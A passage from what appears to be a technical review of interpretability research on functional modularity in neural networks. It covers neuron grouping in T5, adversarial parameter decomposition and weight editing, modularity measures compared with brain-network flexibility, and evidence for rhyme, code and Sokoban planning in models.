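They then divided each feed-forward sublayer of T5 into 16 groups, using an existing method based on correlations between neurons. The grouping only labels neurons and doesn't change the model's computation. They called a group functional if specialized neurons were significantly more common in it than expected by chance.

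| Kind of test | Functional groups in T5 | Functional groups with random grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

Grouping by correlation therefore makes a large difference for language tasks and only a modest one for word senses.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether T5 depended on such groups by dividing each of its last four layers into 96 groups and adding random noise to the ones that scored highest on four datasets. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in these layers, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they added noise to more than 6% of the neurons, accuracy fell more if the neurons made up whole groups than if the same number were top-ranked individual neurons. They concluded that the neurons in a group cooperate.

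However, the same groups also mattered for five datasets that were not used to choose them. They may be important for classification tasks in general, or for nearly everything the model does. The comparisons included individual neurons but not random groups, which would have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and ranked groups and neurons by their test scores at successive checkpoints. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints reached 0.9 for groups after about 15% of training, while neurons took until about 75% to stabilize. Zhou and colleagues found that groups also stabilized before neurons in MoE models, where averaging over many neurons may explain part of the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, random groups stabilized more slowly than the real ones, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.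 For T5, the groups came from the final checkpoint, so the result shows that neurons that end up in one group already had a stable joint profile early in training, but not that the group could have been identified then.

### Weights as a sum of removable pieces

A grouping of whole neurons cannot separate two jobs that share a neuron. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weight matrices without regard to neurons. It writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

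W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it has only one direction of output. For an input x it gives

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

so it reads how far x points along v and writes that much of u. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, 5) gives (0, 6), while the input (0, 5) gives (0, 0). Removing the piece would make no difference to the second input. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

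There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for choosing among them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, looked for pieces of which only a few matter on any one input. They trained the pieces together with small networks that predict each piece's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. In each training step they multiplied every piece by a mask

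m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Four losses then require that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the output stays the same when the masks cover every layer, that it stays the same when they cover one layer at a time, and that the importance values are small.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Its predecessor stored every component as a vector the size of the whole network, which made it impractical for models much larger than these.

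The random masks matter because removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one alters it. A decomposition could also contain a separate invented piece for every training text, with all the others marked unimportant on that text. It would reproduce every output without explaining how the network works. Such a decomposition fails when the random masks leave some of the other invented pieces switched on, because those pieces interfere.

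### Four requirements and five losses

Random masks seldom produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a search for masks that make the output as wrong as possible. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How training pursues it |
|---|---|---|
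| Parameter-faithful | The pieces add up to the original weights | A penalty on the remainder, W − Σ uvᵀ |
| Minimal | As few pieces as possible matter on any input | A penalty on the importance values |
| Mechanistically faithful | The pieces that matter give the right output, whichever of the others are present | Two output-matching losses, one with random masks and one with adversarial masks |
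| Simple | Each piece does as little as possible | The rank-one form, and a penalty on frequent use |

The total loss is a weighted sum of these five terms:

β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The output-matching losses use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are identical. The importance loss is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training.

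The frequency loss addresses a gap in the other terms, which is that one rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when v · x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. If s is the sum of a piece's gᵖ values over a batch, the frequency loss is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). A piece that matters fully on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 units to the loss, while two pieces that matter fully on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 together. Splitting a piece therefore lowers the frequency loss if its uses are separate.

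### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 pieces were still in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token.

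The next table compares the original model with versions built only from the pieces. For each version, the last column gives the share of the original model's training after which the original had the same loss as that version.

| Pieces in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
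| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but not the refinements it learned during most of its training. The requirement that the rest be removable in any combination is only loosely met. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging masks and 25.3 after 160 steps, by which point the output was unrelated to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny disturbances from many pieces that otherwise hardly matter, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

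Not all pieces are selective. Two in the second attention sublayer matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and together they direct attention to the preceding tokens. Their weights span several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, so studying one head at a time would miss part of this mechanism.

The number of pieces in use does not seem to depend on how many the researchers provide. When they varied the supply from half to four times the usual number, the number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, they found related pieces rather than the same ones. They matched each piece with its closest counterpart from another run. The average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.52 for the directions the pieces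 read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces.

### One prediction and one edit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues again used adversarial masks to find the pieces that matter for this prediction, and kept 150, counting a piece separately at each token where it matters. In one of the two strongest routes, pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". In the other, pieces in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. When they removed the last piece of the first route, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

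Repeating the search without adversarial or random masks left only six pieces, nearly all from the same two routes. Those six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the whole model, because they leave out routes that favour other words. Adversarial masks on the other pieces lowered the probability to below 0.0005. A set of parts can therefore be enough to produce an output and still be a small fraction of what the model uses.

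For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces kept for the princess, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including the route from the verb. The pieces that carried femaleness did not reappear. This is direct evidence that the model combines fixed parts differently for different inputs. The exact overlap is less informative because the two searches used different penalties on the number of pieces.

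The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and replaced its output direction u with

new u = −α × (unit vector that raises the score of "o")

where α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative for this piece on emoticons. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". For comparison, they trained small add-ons to the same matrix, known as LoRA adapters, to do the same thing. Adapters trained on only ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. Those trained on 947 examples were better on both counts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

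*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a more demanding edit. Its method decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest undivided. In a 12-layer transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey identified pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they swapped the output directions within two pairs of these pieces, the model swapped the two abbreviations, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The training had not optimized the pieces for such swaps. However, these are short memorized phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

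### Larger models and a rival decomposition

The amount of computation required is one obstacle to decomposing larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition to find the 1,638 pieces that the four-layer model uses on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried. If a model has several redundant mechanisms for one task, though, the method may keep one and leave the others in the remainder. An assessor who removed the pieces it found could then miss a backup mechanism.

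VPD may also work less well at scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared VPD with the paper's own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model read four texts on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
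|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In Bushnaq and colleagues' own tests on the four-layer model, VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features that competing methods found. The poor results on the larger models may therefore be due to the models' size, or to Cao and colleagues decomposing one matrix at a time when VPD was designed to decompose all of a model's matrices together.

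ASPD learns features of the hidden state and uses one feature to switch each piece of a weight matrix on and off. It requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, but omits the losses that make VPD's pieces independently removable. Its pieces are easier to interpret than VPD's, and editing them had more selective effects. But ASPD does not test whether the inactive pieces could be present in any combination without changing the model's output, so it supports a weaker claim about which parts the model uses.

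### Fixed parts with changing use

Among the approaches covered so far, VPD most clearly explains how parts can persist while the set of active parts changes. Its parts are fixed directions in the stored weights, and only their importance varies with the input. Engineers set the boundaries between experts before training, whether or not the model's functions follow them, while VPD draws boundaries according to what the model can do without. It also lists about 10,000 parts, whereas a description by linear maps would be endless.

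Unlike a router, the network that estimates importance in VPD is not part of the model. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes, and it takes input from all the layers at once, including the hidden states of later tokens. An assessor therefore cannot treat its selections as decisions that the model makes.

Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it could not be split into functional units. But the procedure will return a list of pieces for any network, so the evidence that the pieces are real has to come from how well they meet the requirements. On the four-layer model, they meet them only in part. The disagreement between runs could mean that training stopped short of the best decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also think it quite possible that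 many decompositions are equally good and that there is no single true set of pieces.

A rank-one piece is also far too small to be a planner or a world model. To find larger components, the researchers cluster pieces that tend to matter on the same tokens. This method doesn't account for pieces that work together from different positions in a text, as pieces in an attention sublayer often do. It could therefore split up a planner that forms a plan at one token and uses it several words later.

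## Measuring functional modularity that shifts with input and time

Researchers can also look for larger components by analyzing the wiring, the units' activity or the effects of removing units, and these methods can find different modules in the same network. The results can also depend on which inputs and what time span the researchers choose to measure.

### Wiring and function

A network has structural modularity if its units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Functional specialization is a matter of what each group does. The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the network with a random one in which every unit keeps its number of connections:

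Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), summing over pairs of units in the same group

Here M is the number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i connects to unit j and 0 if not, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance of that connection in the random network. Q is therefore the share of connections inside groups, minus the share expected by chance.

Take two sub-networks of n units each. Every unit connects to all the units in its own sub-network, and a fraction p of the n² possible cross-connections exists in each direction. Of the 2n² + 2pn² connections, 2n² are internal, a share of 1/(1 + p). Chance would give one half, so

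Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

With every cross-connection present, Q is 0. With a tenth of them (p = 0.1), it is 0.9/2.2 ≈ 0.41, and with a hundredth (p = 0.01), it is 0.99/2.02 ≈ 0.49. The maximum for two groups is 0.5, so once few cross-connections remain, removing more barely changes Q.

### Two digits and two modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used such pairs of sub-networks, or modules, to test whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. Each network received two handwritten digits and had to output one of them if both were even or both odd, and the other if not. In the basic design, each module received only one digit. It could recognize that digit on its own and needed only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was even or odd. The modules were recurrent,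 meaning that their state at one time step feeds into the next, and they ran for two to five steps.

Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and measured specialization in three ways. In module probing, they trained a separate classifier to identify a digit from one module's state. In module ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules' states, then masked one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit. Third, they measured how strongly a module's states correlate across examples that share one digit but differ in the other.

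They rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. Suppose a probe on one module identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 28% of the time. Chance is 10%, so these become 0.9 and 0.2. The module's score is the difference, 0.7. If the other module has the same two results with the digits swapped, its score is −0.7. The network's specialization is half the distance between the two scores, also 0.7.

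With 25 neurons per module, all three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. The sharp rise is partly due to Q's compressed scale. At p = 0.1, about 60 cross-connections remain in each direction, while a single connection each way gives a Q of 0.498. Still, a researcher who knew only that Q was above 0.4 would call such a network highly modular and could wrongly infer that its modules did different jobs.

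*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises because structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if paths of several steps also stay within module boundaries. In these densely connected modules, a signal that crosses between modules over one connection can reach every unit in the other module one step later.

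The modules shared far more information than the task required. If a module learned only whether the other digit was even or odd, a probe could guess that digit correctly one time in five, which rescales to 0.11. The network's specialization would then be about 0.89.

None of the three measures shows what the network relies on. Even the ablation measure tests a newly trained classifier rather than the network's own answer.

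### When specialization appears

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the resources and the architecture. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialized less. Some of this effect could come from the measure, since a probe trained on such pairs could predict the second digit from the first. Modules specialized more when they received letters from two separate sets.

Scarce resources also increased specialization. When each module received one digit, specialization depended mostly on the number of cross-connections. When both modules received both digits, it was weaker overall and depended mainly on module size, emerging when a module had too few neurons to recognize both digits.

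Specialization was also lower when each module had its own output and the more confident one determined the answer. One module often made all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that having one module decide while the other supplies information is itself a kind of specialization, but their measures cannot detect it. An assessor looking for a planner could similarly miss it by testing only whether modules divide the work by subject.

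A network's activity can also divide into modules when its wiring does not. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals, with a penalty on how much information the activity of one half carried about the other. They calculated Q from both the correlations between neurons and the weights. Without a further penalty on large weights, Q was 0.380 for activity and only 0.013 for wiring. With that penalty, the figures were 0.375 and 0.088. During training, activity divided before the weights did. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialization drives structural specialization, but their main penalty acted directly on activity, which could explain why activity changed first.

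### Specialization from one step to the next

Béna and Goodman also measured the modules' specialization at every time step, using networks in which two modules each saw one digit and fed a common output. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. The images did not change, so further communication added little information. When the researchers added fresh noise to the images at each step, the modules had new information to exchange, and specialization kept falling.

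In another version, each digit emerged from noise at a random moment. Neither module was specialized before the first digit appeared. Once it did, both its own module and the other module, which had no other digit to process, began to specialize in it. When the second digit appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and this specialization later faded. These changes happened faster in networks with more cross-connections.

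The weights were the same at every step, so the modules' roles changed only because the information reaching them did. However, a probe detects what information a module holds, not where it was computed. If a module's state suddenly identifies both digits, the module may have started processing the second digit itself, or it may just have received its partner's result. The fading therefore shows that the modules came to hold similar information, but not that they began to do the same work.

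### Whether sub-tasks share weights

Fixing the modules in advance, as Béna and Goodman did, could miss a division that runs across them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead searched for modules among individual weights. They froze a trained network, chose one sub-task, and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. The remaining weights are enough for the sub-task but may not be all that the network uses, as with the small sets of pieces in parameter decomposition.

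They wanted to know whether networks use different weights for different functions and the same weights for the same function. For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers through the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, so the networks partly separated them.

For the second question, the networks had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They could have used one adder for both. Csordás and colleagues found a mask that selected the weights for the first sum, then tested the network with only those weights and again with only the remaining ones.

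| Weights kept | Network | Correct on a + b | Correct on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | Feed-forward | 100% | 1% |
| All other weights | Feed-forward | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for a + b | LSTM | 100% | 1% |
| All other weights | LSTM | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, even when they could handle the sums one at a time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both carry the numbers to the adder and transform them. An expert layer removes part of this difficulty because its router can send tokens from any position to the same expert.

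The result means that a network may perform the same function in several places, and the place it uses can depend on where the information enters. An assessor who found and removed the adder for a + b would leave the computation of c + d almost intact.

Another of their experiments trained one network on a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. Weights used for earlier tasks stayed frozen, and later tasks began to reuse them only when free weights ran out. Scarcity reduced duplicated work both here and in Béna and Goodman's study, although their finding that scarcity leads to specialization seems to conflict with this reuse. Béna and Goodman's small modules could not each recognize both digits, and the full network in this experiment could not learn the same function again.

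### Grouping units by causes or by effects

Another approach is to group units that do similar things, where "similar" can refer to what activates the units or to what they affect. For example, two units might both respond to a loop at the top of a handwritten digit, but one makes the answer "9" more likely while the other makes "4" less likely. These units have the same cause but different effects. A third unit that responds to a straight tail might also make "9" more likely, so it would have the same effect as the first unit but a different cause.

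In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the two approaches in 249 small networks trained to recognize digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The "upstream" measures count two units as similar if their activity varies together across inputs, or if they are sensitive to the same pixels. The "downstream" measures compare the units' effects on the outputs, or use how one unit's effect on the error depends on the other unit. Lange and colleagues used each of these four measures with and without rescaling, which gave eight versions. For each version, they treated the similarities as connections and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

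The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training narrowed this gap only slightly, and much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. Digit recognition may not divide into sub-tasks at all, so the disagreement might be smaller on a task that does.

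They also found that a high Q need not indicate a division of labour. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than the other training methods they tried, but it did so by making units within each group near-copies of one another.

The distinction also applies to MoE models. A table of routing shares groups experts by the inputs routed to them, while ablation groups them by what they affect. This may be one reason that how often the router selects an expert predicts so little about the damage from removing it.

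Lange and colleagues grouped whole units, but functions can also divide along directions that mix many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociation, in which removing one part damages task A and spares task B, while removing another does the reverse. In one type of recurrent network, removing groups of units gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Removing sets of directions found by rotating the space of activity gave 0.37, and using a more general linear transformation instead of a rotation gave 0.47. Saha and colleagues tested the removals on data they had not used to find the directions. A network can therefore have separable functions even if no division of its units reveals them.

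### Flexibility in brain networks

Neuroscientists can measure how often a part changes modules. In *Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning*, Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues (2010) analysed brain scans of 18 people who practised finger sequences in three sessions. They divided the brain into 112 regions and each session into 25 windows of about three and a half minutes. Within each window, they defined the strength of the link between two regions as how closely their fluctuations in activity matched.

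They then linked each region to itself in the neighbouring windows and searched for the grouping with the highest Q across the whole stack. As *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) explains, grouping all the layers at once keeps the labels consistent, so that a module in one window is easy to identify in another. The flexibility of region i is

fᵢ = number of times region i changes module / number of consecutive pairs of windows

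With 25 windows there are 24 such pairs, so a region that changes three times has a flexibility of 3/24 = 0.125. The network's flexibility is the average over all regions. It was 0.027 in the first session and 0.030 in the second, or less than one change per region per session. The supplement's text gives about 0.30, but its table gives the lower figures used here. People with higher flexibility in one session tended to learn more in the next.

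High flexibility can be a sign of disorder. Flexibility in the first session rose to 0.041 when Bassett and colleagues scrambled the links within each window, and to 0.070 when they linked each region to a random one in the next window. Measured flexibility also depends on how strongly the analysis ties a region to itself from window to window. *Stability of spontaneous, correlated activity in mouse auditory cortex* (2018) used only settings that made flexibility neither 0 nor 1.

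### From time windows to kinds of input

Researchers could apply the measure to an artificial network by replacing the time windows with kinds of input, such as code, letters and arithmetic problems. This is easier than in a brain in one respect, because every unit has a fixed identity and researchers can record its activity exactly. But they would have to settle several other matters.

A single input gives each unit one activity value at each position, which may be too few values to estimate correlations. Each "window" would therefore need to be a set of similar inputs, large enough to estimate links reliably but narrow enough not to mix different uses of the same units. Kinds of input also have no natural order, so nothing determines which windows are neighbours. Researchers could link every window to every other and define a unit's flexibility as the share of window pairs in which it belongs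 to different modules. Order may matter little, since shuffling the windows left average flexibility unchanged in the brain data.

In an MoE model, an idle expert has no links, so researchers would have to decide whether going idle counts as changing module. They would also need scrambled networks for comparison and many repeated searches, because very different groupings can have almost the same Q. Bassett and colleagues ran each search 100 times, and their study took about 10,000 processor-days for networks of 112 regions. A single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly 900 times as many expert neurons as those networks had regions. In networks that large, maximizing Q also tends to merge small modules into bigger ones.

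Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured influence directly instead of using correlations. They pushed the output of one attention head in a fixed direction and recorded the response at later sites. The prompts listed which of three links existed between points A, B and C. Only the question changed, asking either whether A led to C through B or whether A linked to C directly. In one Falcon model, the influence of an early head on a later one rose from 0.0107 with the first question to 0.0238 with the second, while the early head's influence on another head changed from negative to slightly positive.

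In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also edited an early hidden state, without changing the written question, so that the model read fact 2 instead of fact 1. The answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. The two heads they tracked switched from responding mainly to fact 1 to responding mainly to fact 2. But restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so the switch did not depend on either head alone. The study shows that links between fixed parts change with the task, but it gives no flexibility score because Mohapatra and Bassett did not sort the heads into modules.

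### How averaging can erase or create modules

Suppose a network has four units, A to D, and receives two types of input equally often. On type 1, A always matches B and C always matches D, but the two pairs vary independently. On type 2, A matches C and B matches D. The table shows the correlations within each type and across all inputs, assuming each unit is on half the time for both types.

| Pair of units | Type 1 | Type 2 | Both types pooled |
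|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For each type, the network divides perfectly into two modules. In the pooled data, averaging gives every unit two equally strong partners. No grouping then does better than chance, so neither set of modules can be detected.

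Pooling input types can also create modules. Suppose instead that all four units vary independently within each type, with a standard deviation of 1. A and B average 10 on type 1 and 0 on type 2, while C and D do the reverse. In the pooled data, A and B have a correlation of 0.96, as do C and D, while A and C have a correlation of −0.96. A researcher who kept only positive correlations would find two modules. One who ignored the signs, as Lange and colleagues did, would put all four units in one group. Neither grouping exists within a single input type, where the units are independent.

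Measuring each kind of input separately avoids both errors if the researcher has chosen the right kinds. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most important neurons for each task and then compares the sets. But if a unit works with different units at different points in a task, such as different steps of a proof, averaging over the task causes the same problem.

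*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) scores each neuron's contribution on individual prompts, links neurons that repeatedly score highly together, and searches the resulting graph for groups. One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed all feed-forward neurons in those layers except this group and four neurons that are always active, the model's predictions hardly changed (a median KL divergence of 0.053).

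Such tests on new prompts can expose groups that exist only because of pooling. They are less useful for finding groups that pooling has erased, because the graph combines all the prompts before the search begins. In the four-unit example, A would have equally strong links to B and C, and the graph would not show that A never works with both at once.

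## Planning, world models and goals that operate on only some inputs

Researchers can test for one suspected function, such as planning a rhyme, on individual inputs instead of pooling prompts. They have looked for planners, world models and goals this way. The networks they studied had no expert routers, except possibly Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose architecture is not public. These studies therefore show when a part of a network affects the output, but not when a router would select that part.

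### Planning some tokens and improvising others

To complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a language model could first choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" and then write a line that leads to it. It could also write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods may produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which method it used.

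Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it started the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead of "a starving rabbit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of evidence into two criteria. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later token if it meets both:

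- **Future-token encoding.** The feature's output direction, converted directly into scores for the vocabulary, ranks the later token among the highest.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting a multiple of that direction from the hidden state changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

If a feature encodes a later token but affects the text only immediately before the model writes that token, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues left a case unclassified if the token already appeared in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produced nonsense. Testing every feature at every position would take millions of interventions per prompt, so they tested only a set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's prediction.

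Gemma-2-2B, a small dense model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

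Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. They found no clear rule for which tasks the model plans, and they report that it can switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

These counts are less certain than they look. Digits are common in code, and each test covered more than 20,000 combinations of feature and position, so some features will promote a later token by coincidence. The researchers found some features that met both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promoted most was relevant. A large change to the hidden state could also make the model write a different program even if it had no plan. Suppressing equally strong features unrelated to any later token would show how often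 that happens.

Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one task it had to write the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Features for the "2" were active, but so were features for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

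### Separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that larger models plan more, based on five dense Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes the model to write a particular later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce "is", which a model can predict without knowing the capital.

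A better test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate a word such as "accountant" to continue with "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the anticipated word and set them to zero. The models then became less likely to choose "an" where it was correct, but their choice of "a" hardly changed. Raising the features to five times their usual activity had the opposite effect, again only where "an" was correct. So the plan affects the output mainly when it conflicts with the model's default, "a". If a researcher tested only words that take "a", the planning features would appear to do nothing, even in the largest model.

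Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound and boosted those for another. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is forward planning; to test for backward planning, they removed the last word and had the model generate it again, still steering toward the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the line written under steering than after the original line, so it had apparently not written the new line to lead up to the rhyme. They describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and rhymes.

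Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model with

steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for rhyme 2 − average hidden state for rhyme 1)

and added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line as well as the last word, and had the model finish what was left. After "Soaring above bathed in a golden", for example, a model is likely to write "light" even if it has never seen the line it was meant to rhyme with. In all 23 models, lines written for a rhyme led back to that rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering did so at similar rates.

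A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model produced the last word, which may have masked any effect of the line itself on that word. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their steering vectors may carry meaning as well as sound. Many words ending in "-ight" relate to light and darkness, so steering toward that rhyme could change the subject of the line, and the subject alone could lead to "light" or "night".

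Their finding also doesn't contradict the result for Gemma-2-2B, because Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan to write a particular word, and a model could carry a rhyme sound forward before choosing the word.

Maar and colleagues found implicit planning in all the models they tested and call it a "universal mechanism", but they showed only that the models share a behaviour, not that they share a component. They traced the rhyme plan in a single model, Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads were especially important. In four couplets, replacing only these heads' outputs with those they produce under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect the prediction only at certain words, usually late in the line. They contribute little when the model answers questions, where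 a head in a later layer seems to matter more.

These heads are good candidates for a persistent component because an assessor could find them in the same place for every couplet and predict roughly when they will matter. But switching them off would test only for rhyme planning, and the model might still plan its answers with them off.

### One planner for many boards

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes much closer to having a single planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is a recurrent agent called DRC, trained by trial and error, with no built-in simulation of the game. It updates its hidden state three times before each move.

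Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the hidden state for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. While the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the predictions became more accurate.

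They then edited the plans on boards with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction leading onto the long route at its start. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. The same probes showed plausible plans on boards unlike any in training, including some with extra boxes or walls that appeared during play.

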